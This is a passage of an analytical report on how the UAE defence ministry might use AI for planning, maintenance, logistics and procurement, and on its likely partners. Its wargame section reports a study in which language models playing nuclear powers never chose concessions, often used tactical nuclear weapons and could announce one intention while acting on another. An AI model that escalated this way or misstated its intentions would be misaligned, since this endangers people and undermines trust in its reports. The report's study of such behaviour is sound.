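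The US command also uses AI close to the UAE. Egozi's *AI-Driven Alliance*, citing unnamed Israeli defence sources, describes Maven and related tools in the region as combining sensor feeds and prioritising targets while keeping a person involved. This does not establish that the Emirati ministry has or wants such a system, though Emirati companies sell similar products.

### Planning

Military staffs call a candidate plan a course of action. A language model can draft one from papers the staff already reads, such as the commander's orders, the intelligence summary and the list of available units. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes an early example, COA-GPT, which takes a mission as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. The system puts military doctrine into the prompt along with the mission, so nobody has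 to retrain the model.

Suppose a planner asks for three ways to get fuel to a forward base within two days. The model might suggest a road convoy, a ship to a nearby port, and a combination of the two. Ordinary software can check each plan against tanker capacity, distances and driving hours. The staff then look for omissions, act out how an opponent might respond, and compare the plans for speed, cost and risk before the commander chooses. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that researchers have also proposed AI-enabled wargames for this comparison.

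For decades, armed forces have also used a different kind of planning software, called optimisation software, which solves exactly stated problems. Suppose depot A holds 40 pallets, depot B holds 20, and two bases need 30 each. Sending a pallet from A costs 20 dirhams to the first base and 40 to the second, while sending one from B costs 30 to either. In the cheapest plan, A sends 30 pallets to the first base and 10 to the second, and B sends all 20 of its pallets to the second. This costs 1,600 dirhams, and the software can prove that no other plan costs less.

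The proof applies only to the problem as entered. If a bridge on the cheap route is closed and nobody has entered the closure, the plan will be mathematically correct but unusable. A language model may well identify the closure, since it works from the written reports, but it may also plan to send 45 pallets from a depot that holds 40. In a sensible design, the language model turns an officer's request into quantities and limits, the officer checks them, and the optimisation software calculates the plan.

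#### Tests against human planners

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with military staff in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in 2025, participants had to plan strikes on a set of targets using given aircraft and weapons. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025), though not all of the AI plans would have worked. An Air Force general explained in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* that the errors were subtle, such as the wrong sensor for the weather.

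The U.S. Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two suppliers' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of those 300 would be faulty. No staff could check them all, so in practice officers would read only the few that the software ranked highest, making the ranking as important as the plans.

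The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Henley's official Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The organisers observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

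Those numbers compare the best of several tools with typical human performance under difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing material beforehand, including the spreadsheets.

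The simulation in the third experiment did not fully include weather, which was the source of the published example of an error in the second. Organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The experiment is still good evidence that software can process 20 pages of new material and draft usable options faster than people under pressure, but it shows little about how the software would compare with experienced staff on a familiar task.

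#### What language models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, an earlier part of planning in which the staff set out the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Military planners invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis. Another AI model graded the results. On a sample that four human planners had also graded, it agreed with their majority 78% of the time.

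The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, the average pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points that required several documents, and 33% for judgements that no document stated. About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one case, the papers named seven partner governments, but the model wrote only of "willing regional partners". An officer would see no error in that sentence but couldn't use it for planning.

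The models also made three to five listed mistakes in each analysis, about two of them critical. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high changed their scores by no more than 0.08, and not always upwards, on a scale where a perfect analysis gets 1.

No human planner wrote an analysis for comparison, so a competent staff might score higher or lower than 62%. The planners who graded the sample agreed with one another only moderately. A 3,000-word limit also cut off some answers, and models scored higher without it. Most of the failures in the test are omissions, so checking each sentence of a draft for accuracy will miss them. Officers would do better to list the necessary points themselves before they read the machine's version, which also guards against trusting it too readily.

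#### Wargames

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

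In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

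The wording of the scenario also greatly changed behaviour. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games.

The study included only 21 games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. The models were playing to win a game with fixed rules, and no human teams played it for comparison. Drafting options for a military staff is a different task, and newer models may behave differently. Still, real military requests nearly always come with a deadline. A cautious staff could give a model the same request with and without a deadline and compare the answers. They could also require at least one option that involves backing down, since these models never produced one on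 their own.

### Maintenance

In reactive maintenance, an army's mechanics repair a truck after it breaks down. In preventive maintenance, they replace parts on a schedule, such as a tyre every 30,000 miles, whatever the part's condition. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past repair records to estimate when a particular part will fail, so that mechanics can change it shortly before. A model might detect that gearboxes tend to fail within a month when their temperature and vibration rise together, and send the workshop an alert.

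Because failures are rare, alerts that a vehicle is about to fail are less reliable than the model's detection rate suggests. Suppose an army has 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are about to fail. A model catches 90% of those, or 18, and misses two. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49. The workshop gets 67 alerts, of which 18, about 27%, are right.

A model can save money even when nearly three in four of its alerts are false. If a check costs 500 dirhams and catching a fault early saves 10,000 compared with a breakdown on the road, the 67 checks cost 33,500 dirhams and the 18 early repairs save 180,000. That is a gain of 146,500 dirhams before the cost of sensors and software. Checking all 1,000 vehicles without a model would cost 500,000 dirhams and save 200,000.

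In this example, there are 67 checks for every 18 faults, so catching a fault early has to save about 3.7 times the cost of a check. If mechanics had to take out the gearbox to inspect it, at 3,000 dirhams a time, the army would lose 21,000 dirhams. It would also lose money if they replaced the part after every alert without checking it, because the 49 needless replacements alone would cost 196,000 dirhams, at 4,000 per part. The share of correct alerts also depends on how many vehicles are failing. If only five of the 1,000 were about to fail, the same model would be right in about 8% of its alerts.

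Safety matters as well as money. Sensors on a US Army Apache helicopter once detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and a commander said the warning may have saved two lives. An air force would gladly accept many false alerts for a part like that.

#### What the auditors found

The Apache case comes from *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In the same report, the US Army said that predictive maintenance on about 2,500 wheeled vehicles had avoided $24 million in costs over six years, or $1,600 per vehicle per year, compared with the $2,000 to $12,500 that the trucking industry claims. The Marine Corps reported that its amphibious vehicles had 32% less downtime after 18 months and needed 69% fewer maintenance hours, but that their availability rose by only 6%.

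The armed services supplied these figures themselves, and most had no good way to prove them. Army officials told GAO they lacked the measures and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. If the Army had also bought new trucks or driven fewer miles, the savings might have appeared anyway.

The larger finding was that the services were not regularly replacing parts on the basis of forecasts, 20 years after the Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) was meant to test whether the methods met their cost and availability goals, but the auditors changed the question during planning because the services had not fully implemented them.

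By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations. Every service now has a body in charge of predictive maintenance. Six of the seven recommendations still open are about setting measures or monitoring results, so most of the services still can't say with much confidence how well predictive maintenance works. The Navy is the exception, with both measures and a dashboard for reporting them.

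DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) reported in August that most of the US Air Force's AI work on maintenance was still in experimentation or market research. Some older engines already have AI maintenance software, and the B-52 bomber should get it within a year. A colonel responsible for bombers said turning old maintenance data into reliable predictions is "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice".

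Mechanics also have to trust the alerts. During the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew did not act on them, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The crew responded more often after engineers corrected the algorithms and coached them. One airline claims that over 95% of its alerts are valid, compared with 27% in the invented example. An understaffed workshop will need a rate closer to the airline's before it opens up machines that still run.

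This record is a reason to expect slow progress in the UAE. If the ministry falls under the federal programme, it has until April 2028 to show results, whereas the US services have had more than 20 years. A smaller force with newer equipment might move faster, but newer equipment has fewer past failures on which to train a model.

### Spare parts

Predicting that a part will fail is of little use if no replacement is in stock. US Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker aircraft. Predictions can also make shortages temporarily worse, because units request new parts before returning the old ones for overhaul. In *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*, Luckenbaugh (2026) reported in May that shortages of parts and trained mechanics still affected American vehicles, ships and aircraft. In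 *The NAO exposes the problems of the UK F-35 Lightning Force*, Molinelli (2025) reported that British auditors traced the low availability of F-35 jets to a lack of spares, key staff and infrastructure.

Software can help depots decide how many parts to hold. If a depot uses ten air filters a month and the supplier takes three months to deliver, the storekeeper should reorder when stock falls to 30, plus a reserve. A spreadsheet can calculate this, but a better forecast would also account for the exercise calendar. If a desert exercise in the third month triples that month's use, the depot needs 50 filters over the three months instead of 30.

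All this depends on accurate records, which large defence ministries often lack. The National Audit Office's *Defence inventory management* (2023) examined the British Ministry of Defence, which holds around 460 million items of some 520,000 types, according to corrected figures. The office had originally announced more than 740 million items. Two of the ministry's main inventory systems were about 40 years old, and its central warehouses contained over 105,500 cubic metres of items unfit for use. Computer Weekly reported that the navy's system could record that an item was damaged but not how, so staff could not easily tell whether it was worth repairing.

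Old purchasing rules can distort the records too. British forces once paid for supplies when they used them rather than when the ministry bought them, which encouraged over-ordering. A model trained on orders from those years would treat the excess as normal demand and recommend ordering too much again.

### Procurement and personnel

Procurement software can match a request for "filter, air, heavy truck" to the right catalogue number, compare suppliers' prices, and flag an order that is unusually expensive or that someone has split to stay below an approval limit. Language models can also read long offers and detect, for example, that the cheapest one excludes delivery. An official then checks the relevant passage and decides. The federal procurement agent from May appears to do this kind of work.

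AI can also search for weak points in a supply chain. For example, a ministry with two suppliers for a valve may not notice that both buy the metal casting from the same foundry. An Air Force official told DefenseScoop that companies now offer language models and agents that look for such choke points. Another official said AI helps engineers get through documents on the airworthiness of a tanker aircraft and highlights anything abnormal.

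Some personnel planning needs only a good database. If a unit needs 12 certified radar technicians for an exercise but has 10, and three of their certificates expire beforehand, it will be five short, and planners can use the database to spot this months ahead. Predicting which technicians will resign is a harder statistical task, and a wrong prediction may harm the people concerned. A model trained on past promotions would also tend to favour the sort of people the armed forces promoted before.

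Staffing rules can also undermine these systems. US military policy links the number of mechanics to the number of maintenance hours, so a unit that saves hours could lose posts. The services have granted temporary exemptions that let units spend the saved hours on backlogs instead. An Emirati unit under a similar rule would have good reason not to report the hours it saved.

### Which uses need an agent, and which data come first

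None of the three uses the ministry named strictly requires agentic AI. The table lists the simplest technology that would do each job and what an agent could add.

| Job | Simplest adequate technology | What an agent could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stock levels | Database and a reorder formula | Asks for quotations and chases late deliveries |
| Transport schedules | Optimisation software | Gathers news of delays and requests a new schedule |
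| Failure prediction | Statistical model | Books the workshop and orders the part |
| Comparing supplier offers | Language model, with an official to check | Asks suppliers for missing documents |
| Certificates and postings | Database | Books refresher courses |
| Data fusion | Matching software and image recognition | Requests another drone flight to settle a doubtful match |
| Courses of action | Language model, with staff to check | Tests a draft in simulations and revises it repeatedly |

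Agents are most useful for work that involves many small steps in different systems, such as ordering a part and following up on its delivery. A wrong tyre order costs little, and someone will probably notice when the tyres arrive. Mistakes in the tasks further down the table are more serious and harder to notice. For example, if an agent leaves something out of an early version of a war plan, its repeated revisions could make the omission harder to find.

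At first, the data matter more than the choice between these technologies. Each part needs one catalogue number across all the services. Repair records have to show which part failed, when, and after how much use. Sensor records need a common clock and coordinate system, and a note of each one's source, so analysts can spot stale or copied reports. Planners need current lists of the units, vehicles and people that are actually available.

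It also needs the right to use the data. According to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*, the American office in charge of the F-35 lacks technical data that the military would need to repair the jet independently, because contractors own the data. A country that buys much of its equipment abroad should settle data rights in the purchase contract, since even the largest customer for an aircraft can end up without them.

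A simple way for the ministry to gauge its readiness for AI would be to pick one type of truck and find out how many broke down last year and which part failed in each. If the answer takes weeks to find, the ministry's first project should be to improve its repair records.

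## Who the partners are and what is known of their work

The Ministry of Defence has not publicly named its partners in the April package. Gulf News reported that the overseeing office would work "in collaboration with a group of strategic partners", and no later list has appeared in English or Arabic. Several organisations would fit the description, but none has a documented role in the package.

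Gulf News describes the partners as helping the office to oversee the projects. Read literally, this is weak evidence that they are other government bodies rather than software companies, because a ministry would not normally ask a supplier to supervise its own work. The Global Filipino Magazine describes the office as coordinating implementation alongside the partners, which would fit companies just as well.

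The term "strategic partner" also has a broad meaning. Al Jundi's *UAE Ministry of Defence Signs Strategic Partnership with EDGE Group* (2026) reports that the ministry signed a strategic partnership with EDGE, the state-owned defence group, on 2 July. The agreement made EDGE the Strategic Partner of a military medicine congress that Abu Dhabi was to host in November. It was unrelated to AI, so it does not identify the missing AI partner.

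### The candidates

The table lists the main candidates, with the best-documented links to the ministry first.

| Candidate | What it is | Known link with the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE | State-owned defence group | Contracts for drones and unmanned vehicles, including a self-driving one |
| Tawazun Council | Body that manages military procurement | Awards contracts on the ministry's behalf |
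| UAE Cyber Security Council | Government body for digital security | Cooperation on cybersecurity |
| Task Force Talon Synapse | Planned US-Emirati military AI unit | None stated, but Emirati defence officials met the American side |
| defenseAI | New maker of battle-management software | None stated, but the company is in talks with unnamed defence bodies |
| TACTICAAI, SIRBAI and CENTAURE.AI | Companies using an Abu Dhabi institute's technology | None stated, but SIRBAI has an agreement with EDGE |
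| Presight | Emirati data analysis company | None stated, but it has an agreement with an EDGE subsidiary |

Only EDGE has a known contract with the ministry that almost certainly involves AI, and that contract is for a vehicle. No organisation has publicly confirmed supplying the ministry with AI for planning, data analysis or resource management.

The Cyber Security Council is a plausible partner because any package of connected systems needs protection from hackers. Aletihad's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Ministry of Defence boost strategic collaboration* (2025) reports that the council and the ministry discussed how to unify their efforts on national cybersecurity and wanted to "drive innovation", which could include AI. The talks took place nine months before the April announcement, so they show an existing relationship but not a role in the package.

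### How the ministry buys

According to Binnie's *UMEX 2026*, the Tawazun Council manages the UAE's military procurement and the development of its defence industry. The ministry is the customer, but Tawazun awards the contract and usually announces it. If the April package involved a large public purchase, a Tawazun announcement would be the most likely place to find the supplier's name.

In January 2026, Tawazun announced eight contracts worth a total of AED 2.36 billion (about $640 million) over two days at UMEX and SimTEX, twin exhibitions in Abu Dhabi for unmanned systems and for simulation and training. This was the most recent large batch of contracts before the package. The first four below come from Fast Company Middle East's *UAE signs $240 million defence contracts at UMEX & SimTEX 2026*, with values converted from dollars, and the other four from GulfBase (2026).

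| Day | Purchase | Supplier | AED million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Development of SCORPIO S and SCORPIO M unmanned vehicles | EDGE | 28.9 |
| 1 | Conversion of a gyrocopter into an unmanned logistics aircraft | EDGE | 22.0 |
| 1 | ANAVIA HT-100 unmanned helicopters | EDGE | 661.1 |
| 1 | Remotely operated vehicles | Diveco | 167.5 |
| 2 | Development of an autonomous NIMR vehicle | EDGE | 10.6 |
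| 2 | Development of QX drones | EDGE | 45.1 |
| 2 | ANAVIA HT-750 unmanned helicopters | EDGE | 1,396.1 |
| 2 | Remotely operated bomb-disposal vehicles | Houbara Defence and Security | 8.0 |

The second-day values add up to about AED 20 million less than the total Tawazun gave for that day, so a figure may be wrong or an item may be missing.

None of the eight contracts is for planning, data analysis or resource management software. The two helicopter purchases account for about 87% of the money. The contract for the autonomous NIMR, which is the one most plainly concerned with AI, accounts for less than 0.5%. The QX drones and SCORPIO vehicles may also use AI to navigate, but the published descriptions are too short to confirm it.

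The helicopters could still create a need for AI. EDGE announced that the orders covered 92 HT-750s and 76 HT-100s, according to Binnie. If most of those 168 aircraft carry cameras, analysts will need software to help them review the video.

The lack of a software contract in January is weak evidence about the package. Tawazun's spokesmen said that more contracts would follow on the third day of the exhibition, and the ministry announced its package three months later. A public drone exhibition is also an unlikely place to disclose that the ministry has bought classified planning software. The ministry could also get AI without a separate contract, for example as part of a drone or through FedAI, whose 17 partners are approved for federal work in general.

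### EDGE

EDGE received about 92% of the money in the eight contracts, so it is the obvious first guess for a partner. Its published AI agreements are at an earlier stage than its drone sales. Most are memorandums of understanding or similar documents, in which two organisations state what they intend to do together, usually without committing to buy anything.

At UMEX, EDGE signed an agreement with SIRBAI, which makes software for drone swarms. The drones in a swarm divide work among themselves, so one operator can direct the group instead of steering each aircraft. Al Hammadi's *SIRBAI, EDGE team up to boost AI-powered drone swarm capabilities* describes the agreement as a study of how SIRBAI's technology could work across EDGE's drones and other autonomous platforms. EDGE's stated aim was to use the same capabilities in different settings while keeping control over them, according to Al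 Defaiya's *SIRBAI Partners with EDGE to Advance AI-Powered Swarming Capabilities* (2026).

If the study succeeds, the armed forces could get swarm software in aircraft they already buy from EDGE. The public record would show another drone contract, so outsiders could not easily tell that the purchase included AI.

In a second agreement, which concerns data, EDGE subsidiary Beacon Red signed a memorandum with Presight at a defence exhibition in Rio de Janeiro in 2025. Fast Company Middle East's *EDGE partners with Presight AI to enhance national security through AI* describes Presight as a specialist in analysing large data sets. The memorandum links Presight to EDGE, which has contracts with the ministry, but does not make Presight a supplier to the ministry.

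Presight (2026) announced in May that it and the Abu Dhabi Civil Defence Authority would use AI in public safety and emergency response. Despite its name, the authority is an emergency service and not part of the Ministry of Defence.

EDGE is also testing AI in logistics. Zawya reported that it would pilot a system of unmanned ground vehicles and AI software that moves goods within and between factories. EDGE's partners in the pilot are the Technology Innovation Institute, the autonomous-driving company SteerAI and the robot maker Micropolis. This is the EDGE project closest to the ministry's goal of better resource management, because army depots also have to move goods between buildings. But factories have known routes and few surprises, which may not be true of a depot near a battlefield.

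EDGE's foreign alliances mostly concern hardware. In February 2026 it agreed with Spain's EM&E Group to explore a joint venture in the UAE for remotely operated weapon systems. The companies think the venture could bring in about $1.5 billion of business. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EDGE and EM&E Explore the Establishment of a Joint Defense Venture* (2026) lists local production and technology transfer among the aims. EDGE has also opened an office in Paris.

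### The Technology Innovation Institute's companies

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is an applied research institute in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 three companies built on its technology appeared at Eurosatory, an arms exhibition in Paris. TII's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) describes them as part of a group of Emirati technologies that support EDGE's wider defence business. It does not list the Ministry of Defence as a customer of any of them.

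TACTICAAI is the closest match for the ministry's stated interest in planning and data analysis. It combines satellite images, radar, maps, video, sensor readings, historical records and public information into one picture, then uses generative AI to reason about it. In the earlier example of the boat tracked off the Emirati coast, TACTICAAI might suggest sending a patrol boat to investigate and explain why.

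TII also writes that TACTICAAI can use agentic AI to help define a mission's objective. That goes further than suggesting how to achieve an objective someone else has set. Suppose a commander asks what to do about unidentified boats near an oil terminal. The objective could be to identify them, to keep them away or to protect the terminal if they approach, and each leads to a different plan. A commander who accepts the objective the software suggests without much thought leaves an important part of the decision to the software, even if a person approves every later step.

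SIRBAI's software plans missions for fleets of autonomous machines and coordinates them. Its chief technology officer, Dario Albani, said the software lets operators "supervise the mission rather than micromanage it". Swarms are meant to work this way, but it also means people make fewer of the small decisions.

CENTAURE.AI connects a site's existing cameras and sensors, detects threats and manages incidents until staff resolve them. TII writes that the system can recommend responses or execute them, and that in all three products "the human decides". These statements could both be true if a guard approves each response, or if people decide in advance which responses the system may carry out alone. TII does not specify which responses need approval, which matters because sending armed guards automatically is a much bigger step than locking a gate.

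A supplier wrote these descriptions for an exhibition, and they include no test results or user numbers. They show that Abu Dhabi has companies offering roughly what the ministry wants, but not how well the products work.

### defenseAI

defenseAI, an Emirati software company, announced itself in Abu Dhabi on 23 November 2026 after three years of working in secret. It has more than 100 engineers and sells a suite of four products for managing battles. Technical Review Middle East's *UAE sovereign military AI expands as defenseAI launches C5I suite* gives a short description of each. The right-hand column shows how the products might work together if a radar detected an approaching drone. The example is hypothetical, because the company has not published how the products divide the work.

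| Product | Stated purpose | Possible role against a drone |
|---|---|---|
| battleviewAI | Awareness of the situation and analysis of the battlefield | Shows the drone, its speed and its probable target |
| battlereadyAI | Readiness of forces and systems | Shows which nearby air-defence units have working launchers |
| battleplanAI | Planning and decisions when time is short | Compares ways to stop the drone |
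| battlemindAI | The backbone of the suite, for battle management | Sends the commander's order to the chosen unit and tracks the result |

The company calls this kind of system C5I, which usually stands for command, control, communications, computers, cyber and intelligence. The suite covers every step from the first sign of activity to the "final engagement", meaning the attack on a target. Its scope is therefore closer to that of the Maven Smart System than to that of an office data-analysis tool.

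According to The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026), the company describes the software as open, modular and suitable for operations that cannot depend on a single network, system or location. If the software works as described, other users would keep their maps when a headquarters lost its connection, and a buyer could replace one module without replacing the rest. Both features would matter in a country under missile attack, but the company has not published tests of them.

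The products match the ministry's April aims. battleplanAI corresponds to planning, battleviewAI to data analysis and battlereadyAI, more loosely, to resource management. This is only slight evidence of a connection, because nearly every armed force wants help with those tasks and a company entering the market would likely build products for them.

Hisham Fadel is the company's founder and chief executive, according to published accounts, but they do not identify its shareholders. The company had a large team of engineers before it had announced any sales. The money to pay them could have come from Fadel, private investors, a state fund or an early customer, and knowing the source would help show how close the company is to the government.

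It is also unknown whether the ministry is a customer. Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. defenseAI تطلق أعمالها رسمياً في الدولة* (2026) reports Fadel as saying that some systems were already operating in the field and that the company was talking to defence bodies about their requirements, the aims of their programmes and the systems it would have to connect to. A supplier and a buyer would discuss these subjects before a large contract. The systems in the field could belong to the Emirati armed forces, another security agency or a foreign customer, and some might be trials.

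El Mawkef Al Arabi's *defenseAI الإماراتية تشغّل أنظمتها الدفاعية الأولى* (2026) reported that defenseAI had not disclosed who uses its systems or where. It also said the company had not named its four products, although Technical Review Middle East had listed them four days earlier. The Arabic report probably relied on a shorter version of the company's announcement, but it seems to be right that defenseAI had not disclosed its customers.

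The company could still have been one of the April partners despite its late debut. By April it had been developing its software for well over two years, and the ministry would have had reason not to name a company that was still secret.

### Other companies with suitable products

Many other companies could do some of the work. GulfBase reported that at UMEX the Emirati company Eagle Dynamics Technology Systems showed virtual training systems that use AI to help plan missions and analyse them afterwards. MERSAD, another Emirati company, showed AI-equipped ground and air systems for detection and reconnaissance. Neither appears among the winners of the eight contracts.

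Space42, an Emirati company that combines satellite communications with location data analysis, has signed a memorandum of understanding on national security systems with Leonardo DRS. The American company supplies the US military with AI-enabled computing and displays meant to reduce the burden on commanders, according to AAP's *Space42 and Leonardo DRS Sign MoU*. The agreement shows that both companies, like their competitors, want this kind of business.

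### Task Force Talon Synapse

The clearest official statement about military AI in the UAE since April came from CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East. On 28 July it announced an agreement with the UAE to set up Task Force Talon Synapse, which it described as the first two-country task force focused on speeding up the development of military AI.

The unit will have about 20 American and Emirati staff in Abu Dhabi, with expertise in AI, data and cybersecurity. It will work on AI applications to support intelligence work, protect critical infrastructure and monitor regional security. CENTCOM gave no examples, but the unit might build tools that summarise hundreds of intelligence reports overnight, detect an intruder in a desalination plant's control system, or detect when ships start to avoid part of the Strait of Hormuz.

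Twenty people could test such tools, adapt them and connect them to military data. They could not run them around the clock for two armed forces, so the task force would presumably pass successful tools to larger units.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, discussed the idea in 2025 with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's National Security Adviser. In June 2026 CENTCOM officials met AI industry leaders and Emirati defence officials in the region.

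#### Whether it has launched

CENTCOM announced an "agreement" before the two sides had signed the memorandum of understanding that would set up the task force. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates*, Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, said the first step was to finish the memorandum, which the two sides hoped to sign in the following weeks. The article also said the task force was expected to be fully operational soon, which was ambitious without a signed memorandum. Gulf News likewise expected a formal launch "in the coming weeks".

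More than four months later, no report of a signature or a launch has appeared. The plan may have been delayed, or the unit may have started work without publicity. A team of 20 that handles intelligence would not need a public opening, but CENTCOM's silence is a little surprising because it had called the launch a historic milestone.

#### The Emirati counterpart

CENTCOM did not name the Emirati body that will help run the task force. The only Emirati official it mentioned was Sheikh Tahnoon, the National Security Adviser, whose post is separate from the Ministry of Defence. The involvement of defence officials in June suggests that the ministry or the armed forces will have some part. The work on critical infrastructure would also suit the Cyber Security Council, so the staff could easily come from several bodies.

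The task force and the ministry's April package look like separate projects, even if the same Emirati officers end up working on both. No published account connects them. The task force began as an idea between a US commander and the National Security Adviser, and its three areas do not include resource management or digital government. The two do overlap in subject, because intelligence support is largely data analysis, and the overseeing office would have good reason to follow the work.

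#### The war and the alliance

The task force is working in more urgent circumstances than the package's language about efficient government suggests. DefenseScoop reported in July that the UAE had intercepted thousands of Iranian projectiles, joined strikes on Iran's weapons and supplied data and intelligence to the United States and Israel. Iran had struck critical infrastructure in the UAE, including American data processing facilities.

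The UAE and the US were close before the war. A defence agreement from 1994, updated in 2019, provides for joint training, the storage of US equipment in the UAE and the transfer of advanced weapons. In 2025 officials signed a letter of intent for a wider Major Defense Partnership, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. Nearly 5,000 US service members are in the country, and the task force adds a small specialised team to this existing relationship.

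### What the UAE gains from mixing partners

Foreign partners bring experience that would take the UAE years to acquire alone. CENTCOM has used Maven in a war, and its staff know which alerts analysts ignore and which data arrive too late to be useful. Emirati specialists working beside them could learn this without buying the same software. Shared tools would also help U.S. and Emirati forces when they have to defend the same airspace.

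Domestic companies can give the ministry more control than foreign suppliers. If an enemy starts using a new type of drone, a model trained on older types may miss it. Engineers in Abu Dhabi with access to the code and training data could add recent images and retrain the model. If the ministry had bought a foreign product it couldn't modify, it would have to ask the supplier to do this, and might have to send sensitive images abroad.

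Joint projects are meant to provide both benefits. In May 2026 Tawazun and the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin agreed to set up a cybersecurity centre in the UAE with the Cyber Security Council and the company Data7. Daniel Mouton, Lockheed Martin's regional head, said that local technology, cyber operations and Emirati talent would strengthen one another over time. Tawazun and Lockheed Martin also agreed to set up a facility for chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine into a larger processor. Shareef Hashim Al Hashmi, a Tawazun director quoted by Lockheed Martin, listed AI, autonomous systems and defence among the uses of chiplets.

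These projects match the ministry's April goal of building national capabilities. The benefit depends on what the Emirati staff do. An engineer who helps to design a processor learns much more than one who assembles a finished foreign design, but both kinds of work can be announced as technology transfer. The arrangement also strengthens Lockheed Martin's position in a country that buys a lot of weapons.

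The UAE also spreads its alliances through agreements with American, French and Spanish partners. Stassis, a reporter for Military Times, also mentions its work with the American company Anduril on producing autonomous drones. A country with several suppliers can bargain with each of them and is less exposed if one government blocks an export.

### Objections to the partnerships

A former senior US defence official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, called CENTCOM's description of the task force "unusually broad" and wondered whether it was mainly a signal to others. The official thought Emirati data and intelligence would be useful to the Americans but wanted to know what the UAE would receive in return. The official liked the idea in principle but doubted its value without knowing more.

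Their most practical questions were about what the two sides can share, at which classification level, who approves it, and which networks the team will use. For example, an Emirati patrol and an American satellite might both record the same boat. An American officer could read both records, but an Emirati colleague could read only the patrol's. If software combined the two records into one track, the track would normally take on the stricter access limit, and the Emirati officer could lose access to data on a boat that the UAE's own patrol found.

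One remedy is to share a simplified track with only the boat's position and time. Somebody still needs authority to release it, and if approval takes two hours, the boat will have gone. The task force could avoid the problem by using only unclassified data, but the results would be less useful for intelligence. As the official pointed out, the task force's networks would also be an attractive target for Iranian hackers.

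China is another source of tension. In July the Trump administration reportedly loosened export controls for the UAE and offered it faster access to advanced AI chips, partly to reward its support in the war. Some in Congress and elsewhere in the US government objected because of Chinese influence in the UAE. If their view gained support, Washington could ask the UAE to keep certain suppliers away from shared systems, and the ministry would have less freedom to choose partners than its range of alliances suggests.

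Relying on national companies has its own weaknesses. An Emirati product can still depend on foreign models and chips. And when the state owns the main supplier, it is both buyer and seller, so the ministry may find it awkward to reject a poor product or publish the reasons. EDGE's large share of the January contracts makes this a real concern, though one week's purchases may not be typical. A simple safeguard would be to test each supplier's software on the same old Emirati radar and video records, including some where the right answer is known, before Tawazun awards a contract.

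## Where the systems would run and who could interfere with them

The Ministry of Defence has not said publicly where it will run the systems in its April package. Gokulan reported that the federal strategy calls for at least 90% of agentic systems to run on secure government infrastructure, but that target may not apply to the ministry. If the ministry relies on someone else's computers, it could lose its tools during a war or reveal its plans through the questions its staff ask.

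### The layers

An AI agent that ordered replacement gearboxes for armoured vehicles would need repair records, a network to carry them, chips to run a model, the model itself, and software that lets the model search the stock database and send an order. Different people can control each layer, and an attacker would target each one differently.

| Layer | Who could control it or cut it off | What an attacker could do |
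|---|---|---|
| Data stores | The ministry, or a contractor that owns the repair data | Copy the records, or change a few so that forecasts go wrong |
| Networks | The ministry's security staff, and telecoms companies that own lines between bases | Steal a password, exploit an unpatched computer, or get someone to plug in an infected drive |
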